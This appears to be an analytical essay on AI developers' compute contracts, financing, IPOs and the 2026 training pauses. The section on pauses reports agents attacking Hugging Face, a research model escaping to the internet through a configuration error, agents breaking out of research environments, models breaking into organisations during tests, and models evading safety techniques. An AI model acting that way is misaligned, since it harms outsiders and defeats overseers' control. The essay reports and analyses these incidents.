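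Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to automate AI research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude can lead work without speeding it up, so the index can't show how much research time or compute the company saved. Sevilla and colleagues note that Altman has said OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

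They also describe why a developer might value this more than the savings alone would justify. If one company pulls ahead at the right moment, it could use its better models to speed up its own research and turn a small lead into a very large one. A developer that believes this has reason to give research more chips while paying customers wait, because losing some sales matters less than falling behind permanently. That reason holds as long as the developer thinks automation might speed up progress that much, whether or not it does.

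Mowshowitz calls this "closing the loop" and considers it Anthropic's core business plan. Press reports of the filing partly support that reading. In an amended version, Anthropic said that it uses AI to accelerate its research and may soon reach its internal threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. But Anthropic also said that it had not found that any current model had passed the threshold, and that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

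Those statements fit a plan in which Claude does much of the research and people supervise it, but they don't support a plan to remove people altogether. Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop, but he is paraphrasing the filing, not quoting it. If his paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic is automating research partly because it fears its competitors.

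Forecasters expected this motive to change how developers use their chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by 2027 a leading developer would use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5 to 10% for running the AI systems that do the research. The remaining 35 to 40% would be split between training runs and outside customers. Anthropic's customers already receive a minority of its compute, but that alone does not confirm the forecast, because a developer improving its product for next year's customers would also devote a lot of compute to research. Separate figures for training, experiments and Claude's internal use would help distinguish these motives, but the estimate by Tom's Hardware combines all three.

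## Compute commitments and investor pressure, 2025 to late 2026

A developer has to pay for all its compute, however it divides it between customers and research. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to pay for far more compute than they were using. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. By November 2026 Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers totaled $900.9 billion. Contracts this large give a developer a reason to keep scaling even if its customers and investors lose interest.

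### How a signed contract creates pressure to scale

Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year, so its sales must grow just to cover these bills, before it pays any staff. The bills then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year through 2030. This average is based on a slightly earlier total in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), with $69.8 billion due in the first year and a cumulative $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030.

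Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, against minimum purchase commitments of $265.6 billion, or about 4 cents of promised revenue for each dollar of promised spending. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Anthropic now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, but it told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

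Take-or-pay contracts also reduce what a developer saves by slowing down. If it rents chips by the hour, cancelling a $10 billion training run saves $10 billion. If it has already promised to pay for the chips, cancelling saves almost nothing unless it can use them to serve more customers or rent them to someone else. Even with patient shareholders, a model that would have been a poor use of $10 billion may look worthwhile once the compute costs nothing extra.

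Some financing terms directly reward scaling. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $1.7 billion a year. Each $1 billion of notes would also convert into almost $1.2 billion worth of shares, at other shareholders' expense.

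### Following Amazon's money

Amazon's deal with Anthropic is a clear example of circular finance, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Amazon had invested $8 billion by April 2026, when it agreed to add $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The final contract sets a minimum of $110 billion, and Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less.

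Mint's *Explained* adds that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion instalments, each released when Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity. Anthropic therefore gets the money by getting bigger. (The $18 billion that the Hindustan Times says Amazon has invested may include one of these instalments, since the rest comes to $13 billion.)

The same dollars can count as both Amazon's investment in Anthropic and Amazon's revenue, because the investment helps Anthropic pay its Amazon cloud bill. That revenue helps justify building more data centres, and Anthropic's growth raises the value of Amazon's stake. Amazon also earns fees for reselling Claude. In 2025, Amazon and Google together kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales made through them, according to a Reuters analysis published in Business Standard as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare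 deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Even if Amazon invests all the money it has agreed to or has the option to invest, the total will be $48 billion, or 44% of the $110 billion minimum. Customers and other investors have to supply at least $62 billion.

### When supplier money overstates demand

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, which is known as vendor finance. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If those chips earn the developer $12 billion from outside customers, the chipmaker has helped a sound buyer buy sooner. If they earn only $3 billion, $7 billion of the chipmaker's sales were not supported by revenue from outside customers, and investors who count the full $10 billion as demand for AI will overestimate that demand. Even in the first case, the investment and the order are not independent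 signs of confidence.

Anthropic's spending in early 2026 mostly passes this test, because customers' payments covered its compute bill. In the first half of the year, the company took in $3.93 billion more cash than it paid in running costs (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

Anthropic's future purchases are harder to judge. Anthropic can use the Broadcom notes to pay rent on Broadcom equipment, so Broadcom may be lending Anthropic the money for that rent. The notes are limited to $42 billion, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion rent. Broadcom will report strong sales at first whether or not Anthropic earns enough from its customers to repay the notes, which Broadcom won't know for years.

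Broadcom has also guaranteed part of a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance chips for Anthropic to rent. If Anthropic fails to pay, the lenders can sell the chips, and Broadcom pays the difference if they fetch less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips fetched $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips may be hard to rent to anyone else because fewer companies use them than use Nvidia's. Broadcom's sales are already exposed to Anthropic, and the guarantee adds to that exposure.

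OpenAI is closer to the worrying case because its revenue from customers does not yet cover its costs. Nvidia had offered to invest up to $100 billion in it, and many people took the sum as settled. In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had never promised to invest it all in one round and would go "one step at time" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of supply chain disruption*). The cloud company Oracle was counting on OpenAI's business, so its case for building data centres depended partly on Nvidia's uncertain investment. Oracle quickly announced that it was still confident OpenAI could raise the money to pay.

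### What Anthropic owes, and where it can cancel

The table lists Anthropic's main commitments as Tom's Hardware reported them in October, with a later figure for Google from Infobae. SpaceXAI is the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies.

| Partner | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161.2bn | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only on default |
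| Google (cloud) | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
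| Nscale | up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly; $34.9bn depends on Lambda securing a building in time |
| AMD | over $20bn expected, no fixed sum | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |
| Google and others (future chips) | $125–150bn, estimated | Deliveries 2028 to 2031 | Not disclosed |

A deal's headline value can be a poor guide to what a developer must pay, as with Anthropic's SpaceXAI deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the deal in May, and by October its value had grown to $120.5 billion. But Anthropic could leave in the first half of 2027 after paying roughly $20 billion from December onwards, at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can give notice, so Anthropic could also lose the capacity when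 it needs it most. Anthropic's smaller contract with Amazon is much harder to leave.

### Why the totals run from $518 billion to over $900 billion

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic left its total compute commitments blank in its first public filing. Journalists therefore added up whichever contracts they could see.

| Total | When reported | What it seems to count |
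|---|---|---|
| $518bn | 29 September | Six partners in a confidential draft |
| Over $600bn | 20 October | The same partners, plus Nscale and Lambda |
| $782–807bn | 26 October | Deals priced in the public filing, including future Google chips |
| $895.4bn, then $900.9bn | 2 and 10 November | Anthropic's own total, without those future chips |

The lowest total can be reconstructed from the amounts Reuters reported. The commitments to Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), SpaceXAI ($84.5 billion) and AMD ($20 billion) add up to $518.2 billion. The first four make up 80% of it, which matches the share Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

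Three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported a figure of "over $600 billion", which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) repeats. Adding about $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda to the earlier total gives $604 billion. The Journal also reported talks about another $150 billion of capacity, which would explain why some articles used $750 billion. By the time the public filing appeared, Anthropic had enlarged its deals with SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google, and outside tallies had added as much as $150 billion for the future Google chips.

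Anthropic's own total leaves those chips out but is still larger. It must therefore include more than $200 billion of contracts missing from the tallies, some of which are probably data centre leases, since Anthropic's obligations run until 2045. It also includes $213.8 billion that depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or that Anthropic may have a right to terminate. Without that $213.8 billion, the November total falls to about $680 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion with no fixed dollar commitment, which would raise the full total to nearly $1.08 trillion. The amount due in the next few years matters more for the pace of scaling than any of these totals, because Anthropic may renegotiate a payment due in 2040 several times before then.

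### OpenAI and the cloud companies

Inc. Russia reported in April 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on data centres and chips by 2030. That averages $120 billion a year over five years, more than the revenue the company expects in 2026 ($35 billion) or 2027 ($105 billion). In the same month, OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and expected about 30 gigawatts by 2030. It will need investors' money for much of this expansion, so a weak funding market could limit its scaling long before it limits Anthropic's.

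The forecasts Cahn used put the cloud companies' capex at about $750 billion in 2026. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares Management, put the industry's plans at about $5 trillion between now and 2030. That is roughly $1.2 trillion a year, in line with Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027.

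Anthropic's bills for the next year, $70.7 billion, equal only about 6% of that amount, but this comparison understates how much suppliers depend on Anthropic. A supplier buys a chip upfront and collects rent on it over several years, so one year's rent can support several times as much capex. Smaller cloud companies are less able to absorb a revenue shortfall. CoreWeave planned $37 billion to $39 billion of capex in 2026 and paid $846 million of interest in the third quarter, according to Fakti.bg.

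### How much capacity should a developer buy?

A developer turns customers away if it buys too little compute and pays for idle chips if it buys too much. Economists and operations researchers have a standard way to balance these losses, sometimes called the newsvendor problem after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing the demand.

At Anthropic's revenue of about $6.84 per dollar of serving cost, an extra dollar of capacity earns a profit of $5.84 if customers use it and loses $1 if they don't. The developer should keep buying until the chance that it will need the next unit falls to 1/6.84, or about 15%. At that point it has enough compute to meet demand up to about the 85th percentile of its forecast.

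If researchers can get 50 cents of value from each idle dollar of compute, each excess dollar costs the developer only 50 cents. The developer then buys up to about the 92nd percentile (5.84/(5.84 + 0.50)).

When each sale is very profitable, great uncertainty about demand can lead a developer to order far more compute than it expects to use. Suppose its middle forecast is $20 billion of serving compute, with a two-thirds chance that demand falls between $10 billion and $40 billion. On a lognormal distribution, the 85th percentile is about $41 billion and the 92nd about $53 billion. A developer with Anthropic's margin would order more than twice its middle forecast, even though it thinks most of the extra capacity will probably go unused.

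But $6.84 is an average, and the next customers may pay less. The 50 cents is also an assumed average, and idle chips are worth less to researchers as more of them become available. Other plausible assumptions lower the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Percentile if idle chips are worthless | Percentile if they are worth 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar of compute earns $6.84 | 85th | 92nd |
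| It earns $3, because the developer must cut prices to sell more | 67th | 80th |
| It earns $2.08, because it must also support research | 52nd | 68th |
| The developer can rent short-term compute at twice the price | 50th | 67th |

The $2.08 is Anthropic's revenue per dollar of all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. The last row assumes that the developer can always cover a shortage by paying double, so ordering early saves it only a dollar. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term purchases in the third quarter suggest that a developer can sometimes do this, though Anthropic still couldn't meet all its demand.

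The formula also leaves out bankruptcy. It balances gains in good years against losses in bad ones, but a developer that goes bankrupt in a bad year gets no later gains. Amodei's 2026 warning about bankruptcy applies even when a forecast is off by only a year. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in revenue, expects it to triple each year, and orders $300 billion of compute for the year in which it expects $450 billion. If growth arrives a year late, revenue that year is $150 billion, which is $150 billion less than the compute bill. That shortfall is slightly more than the cash, short-term investments and bank credit Anthropic had at the end of September.

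Two things make bankruptcy less of a deterrent. Suppliers and lenders would bear part of the loss, so a developer may accept a bigger gamble than it would with only its founders' money. Suppliers that own shares in the developer also have reason to renegotiate before it fails. Corey Quinn, chief cloud economist at the software company Duckbill, told CNBC that he expects long agreements like Amazon's to change before they end, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic can't count on such changes, though, and a supplier may ask for a higher price or more shares in exchange.

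Caution in buying compute has so far been a disadvantage. In 2025 Amodei said that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending. OpenAI replied in its April memo to investors that Anthropic's approach now looked "less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive", according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. Anthropic later acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its compute needs and that the shortage had affected its products. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. OpenAI was right about demand in that period, but a year in which demand beat every forecast is weak evidence about how much compute to order for the next year.

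### Investors lose their nerve

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, reported that by late October some investors had refused that price and the company had lowered it to $1.25 trillion. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* cites a later Financial Times report that OpenAI had also cut the amount it was seeking to $20 billion. OpenAI had secured $11 billion by then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. By 1 December OpenAI had extended the deadline but had still not closed the round, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

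Anthropic faced the same doubts before its listing. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), investors who had valued the company at about $2 trillion cut their estimates to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its figures. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

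Buyers then paid $83, above the top of that range. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to NDTV Profit's *Three Reasons Why US Stock Markets Are Falling* (2026). The next day they fell 9.3% to $88.14, which was still 6% above the offering price but 21% below the opening price. By the start of December, Exame put the company's value at about $1.4 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion at the offering, so the shares had probably fallen below $83.

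Technology shares fell heavily on the same day, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 1,261 points, or 5.3%, on 20 November, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). The Hindustan Times, repeating CNBC, also gives 5.3% for the index's fall over October. The newspaper published that figure before Anthropic's listing, so the figure cannot refer to 20 November. Most likely, the index fell by about 5.3% twice, once over October and once on 20 November. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B* gives 6.65% for October, but that is for the Nasdaq 100, a narrower index of large companies.

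Investors were also worried about interest rates, tighter rules on chip exports and Huang's departure from Nvidia, so the fall did not reflect doubts about AI spending alone. But they sold shares in data-centre suppliers more heavily than shares in Anthropic. Weinberg reports that Nvidia, AMD and CoreWeave each fell more than 10% that Friday. This suggests that investors were more worried about how long developers could keep buying chips than about demand for Claude.

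Altman gave chipmakers a similar warning. According to Fakti.bg, he said several of them were planning production on the assumption that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other developers would each buy huge volumes. If three chipmakers each expect to supply 6 gigawatts to a developer that can build only 10, they will together make almost twice as many chips as it can use, even though each forecast could look reasonable on its own. Altman still thought supply was short for now, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand for AMD's products exceeded supply. Altman's warning therefore concerns the factories and orders planned for later years, when OpenAI may also have less money than its suppliers expected.

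### Do investors want speed or restraint?

In the autumn of 2026, investors became less willing to pay for expansion but still wanted growth. Anthropic's expected valuation fell after it disclosed slower revenue growth, and shares in CoreWeave and IREN, two small cloud companies, fell as investors worried about the companies' debts. Investors want developers to earn more from each chip, which does not require building models more slowly. A developer could release a new model sooner or serve more customers with the compute it already has.

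Investor restraint affects the two largest developers unequally, since it can slow OpenAI's expansion but cannot yet slow Anthropic's in the same way. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and bank credit in September, and the listing and private sale added about $105 billion. Even with no revenue, that would cover more than half of its commitments due by the end of 2030. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was larger than the $11 billion it had secured by early November, although part of that loss was share awards, not cash.

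Altman has cited safety as his reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026. He told Fortune in September that going public would be "ill-advised" while the company still had work to do on making its systems behave as intended. Most of the market's fall came later, so weak demand for shares can't be the whole explanation. The delay keeps him from answering to public shareholders, but it leaves OpenAI dependent on private investors who are becoming harder to persuade.

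Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders cannot order them to speed up. Suppliers and lenders can still apply financial pressure by collecting minimum payments or charging higher interest rates. Because developers order compute a year or more ahead, tighter funding now would mostly reduce the capacity they receive from late 2027 onwards. Until then, developers will keep receiving chips under contracts they have already signed, and they have a strong incentive to use them.

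## Whether developers can slow down: pauses and pacing in 2026

Developers with hundreds of billions of dollars of compute on order still stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI halted parts of its training in August and again in September, Anthropic suspended some of its own, and Meta held back a model. Commercial incentives therefore did not rule out restraint. But in February Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop when its safeguards fell short, and by September its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down together.

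### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards a model needs at certain levels of capability and risk. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

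There is a reasonable case for the change. A developer worried enough to stop alone soon loses customers, and the frontier advances without it. The old promise could have seriously harmed Anthropic while making the world little safer.

The promise was most needed when the race is close, because that is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners, but the new policy no longer requires it to stop then. Leads are also short. A developer that is three months ahead and pauses for three months loses its lead, so the condition allows only brief pauses even when it is met.

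Pressure from public shareholders cannot explain the change, because Anthropic made it in February and did not file for its listing until June. In February, Anthropic also risked losing government business over a different principle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, although the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk could also deter other customers. A long pause in development would have threatened far more of its sales, and Anthropic would no longer promise to pause if that meant falling behind.

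### What stopped, and for how long

| Developer | What stopped | How long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
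| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| Meta, by September | Launch of a Muse model | Delayed | Safety and security concerns |

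The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and from Axios. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents communicated through a shared software repository and attacked Hugging Face because they believed it held some of the answers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the delayed run.

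The September halt was shorter but covered more. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, which OpenAI repaired before resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference. The Associated Press connected this pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites, but OpenAI dates the trigger to 20 September.

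OpenAI probably lost more competitive ground by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than from either halt. Reuters reported the shelving on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In late October Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Even so, OpenAI kept winning business, as the growth of Codex that autumn showed.

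Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted the outside cyber evaluations and some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the Muse delay in mid-September while arguing that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

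The cost of OpenAI's two training halts, which lasted about 25 days in total, can only be estimated. At the 2025 rate of $8.3 billion a year, 25 days of research compute would cost about $570 million. If OpenAI's research bill had tripled since then, the figure would be $1.7 billion, about an eighth of its third-quarter operating loss. Both figures assume that every research chip stood idle, but the August halt stopped only some of the training. OpenAI could also have used idle chips to serve customers during the compute shortage, which may have made pausing cheaper.

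### Restraint or damage control?

The halts are evidence against the strongest claim about incentives. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it was seeking new investment, and it shelved a flagship release during a close race. Its compute contracts and need for investors did not prevent either decision.

They are weaker evidence that developers will give up profit for safety. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity connected with its agents. A company whose agents attack outsiders may face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers, so even an owner interested only in profit might stop training until the company had fixed the problem. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same explanation, since a bank is unlikely to give access to its systems to an agent that does not follow instructions.

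Askell and colleagues expected commercial incentives to work best when customers can see the danger and the company pays for the harm. Most of the 2026 incidents met both conditions at least partly. A harder test would be a pause over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, such as signs that a model was hiding its aims. Customers might never notice it, and the developer would have more trouble judging when it had done enough to restart.

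The halts also had little in common with pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development. OpenAI stopped, repaired specific flaws and resumed at full speed. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were all released within three weeks of one another. A 25-day halt sets a developer back 25 days if it then resumes its old pace, while working at half pace for a year sets it back six months.

### Amodei's plan for going slower

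In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", although progress would still seem fast. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could let capabilities outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. He argued that more capable agents could do the same with much worse results.

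The plan has three steps, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out:

1. Developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a model behaves during training.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
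3. Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as well.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not by itself slow development. An evaluator can report that a developer is moving too fast, but the developer still decides what to do about it. The step also costs little relative to Anthropic's revenue. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

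Amodei preferred regulation to voluntary agreement for the second step, because a law also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily towards them. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train and test their models and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold one back, so it is not a fixed probability. The February change of policy had shown how much Anthropic's willingness depended on its rivals, which is a good argument for a legal requirement.

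### How rivals and governments replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. He said pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he seems to have meant something different. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects people from misuse of the model but doesn't address Amodei's first concern, since the developer can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. It might even widen the gap between what developers have and what outsiders know about.

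Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were raising capital while their leaders called for restraint. A developer can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up until the others agree to one. Zuckerberg's refusal was clearer, and he could cite Meta's own delay as evidence that companies can decide for themselves whether to slow down.

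Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". China's Global Times newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto thought this opposition made the plan unlikely to succeed, despite support from other developers.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The measures might help a company notice a problem sooner, but they don't limit how much compute it uses or how soon it releases a model, so all six companies could sign without changing their plans.

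### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus gave investors little reason to expect a slowdown. Mowshowitz interprets the company's position as being that it will admit evaluators but won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, because it thinks further measures have to be industry-wide. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, a draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, since releases drive use and revenue.

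The sales figures support that statement, since models less than six months old brought in at least $13.4 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would not lose all of that revenue in a six-month gap in releases, because many customers would keep using the older models. The gap would do much less damage if rivals paused too, which is Anthropic's argument for acting together.

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that using AI in its own research may advance its models faster than it can develop safety and security measures for them, according to Khaleej Times. Nolan reports a second warning, that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions. Both risk factors describe the same problem that Amodei gave as his reason for slowing down, although lawyers tend to list anything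 that might go wrong to protect a company from later lawsuits.

Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Safety research also competes with model development for compute. The Indian Express reports that in a sample week in July, safety received 6% of the compute Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. At the average spending rate for the first half of the year, 6% is roughly $14 million a week.

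This suggests a way to slow down without leaving chips idle. If Anthropic moved another tenth of its research compute from capabilities to safety, it would still use all the compute it must pay for under its take-or-pay contracts. It could also move chips to customers it currently cannot serve, which would earn it more in the short run. Either move would risk its competitive position a year later, but the contracts do less to prevent slowing down than their size suggests, at least while demand exceeds supply.

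### Who could make Anthropic speed up

Shareholders who want faster scaling have very little power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three protections:

- **Its legal form.** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It has to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.
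- **The founders' vote.** The founders' 50.1% of ordinary votes comes from a single special share that the seven of them hold jointly.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust.** Trustees with no financial interest in the company generally choose and remove a majority of its directors.

Each of the public shareholders' shares in Anthropic carries a vote, but together these shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further, concluding that they have no voice at all. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days and a further 450 days pass.

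All this would let Anthropic slow down but doesn't require it to. Directors who have to balance several interests can reasonably conclude that keeping up with rivals serves humanity best, and Anthropic has long argued that careful developers should be at the frontier. The founders have the final say on ordinary matters, and Mint notes that only four of the seven need to agree. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety.

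The founders' financial incentives may weaken over time. According to Mint, each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock held at the listing and still keep a vote, and the founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%. A founder with little stock left has less to gain from a high share price, but also less to lose from a bad decision, and may still want to win the race for other reasons.

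The February policy change is the best guide to how much these protections achieve. Anthropic had no public shareholders at the time, yet its leaders decided they could not promise to stop if rivals were close behind. Founder control removes pressure from shareholders, but the pressure Anthropic cited came from competitors.

### Who gains from slowing together

The American Conservative calls Amodei's proposal a plan for a cartel. It argues that regulation would burden new companies more than established ones and might also hold back the open models that threaten Anthropic's sales. A compliance bill of $200 million a year is trivial for Anthropic but would put most start-ups out of business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also notes that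 Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares.

In the two-firm contest described earlier, agreeing to spend less nearly doubled each firm's expected profit. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to slow down together even if AI were harmless.

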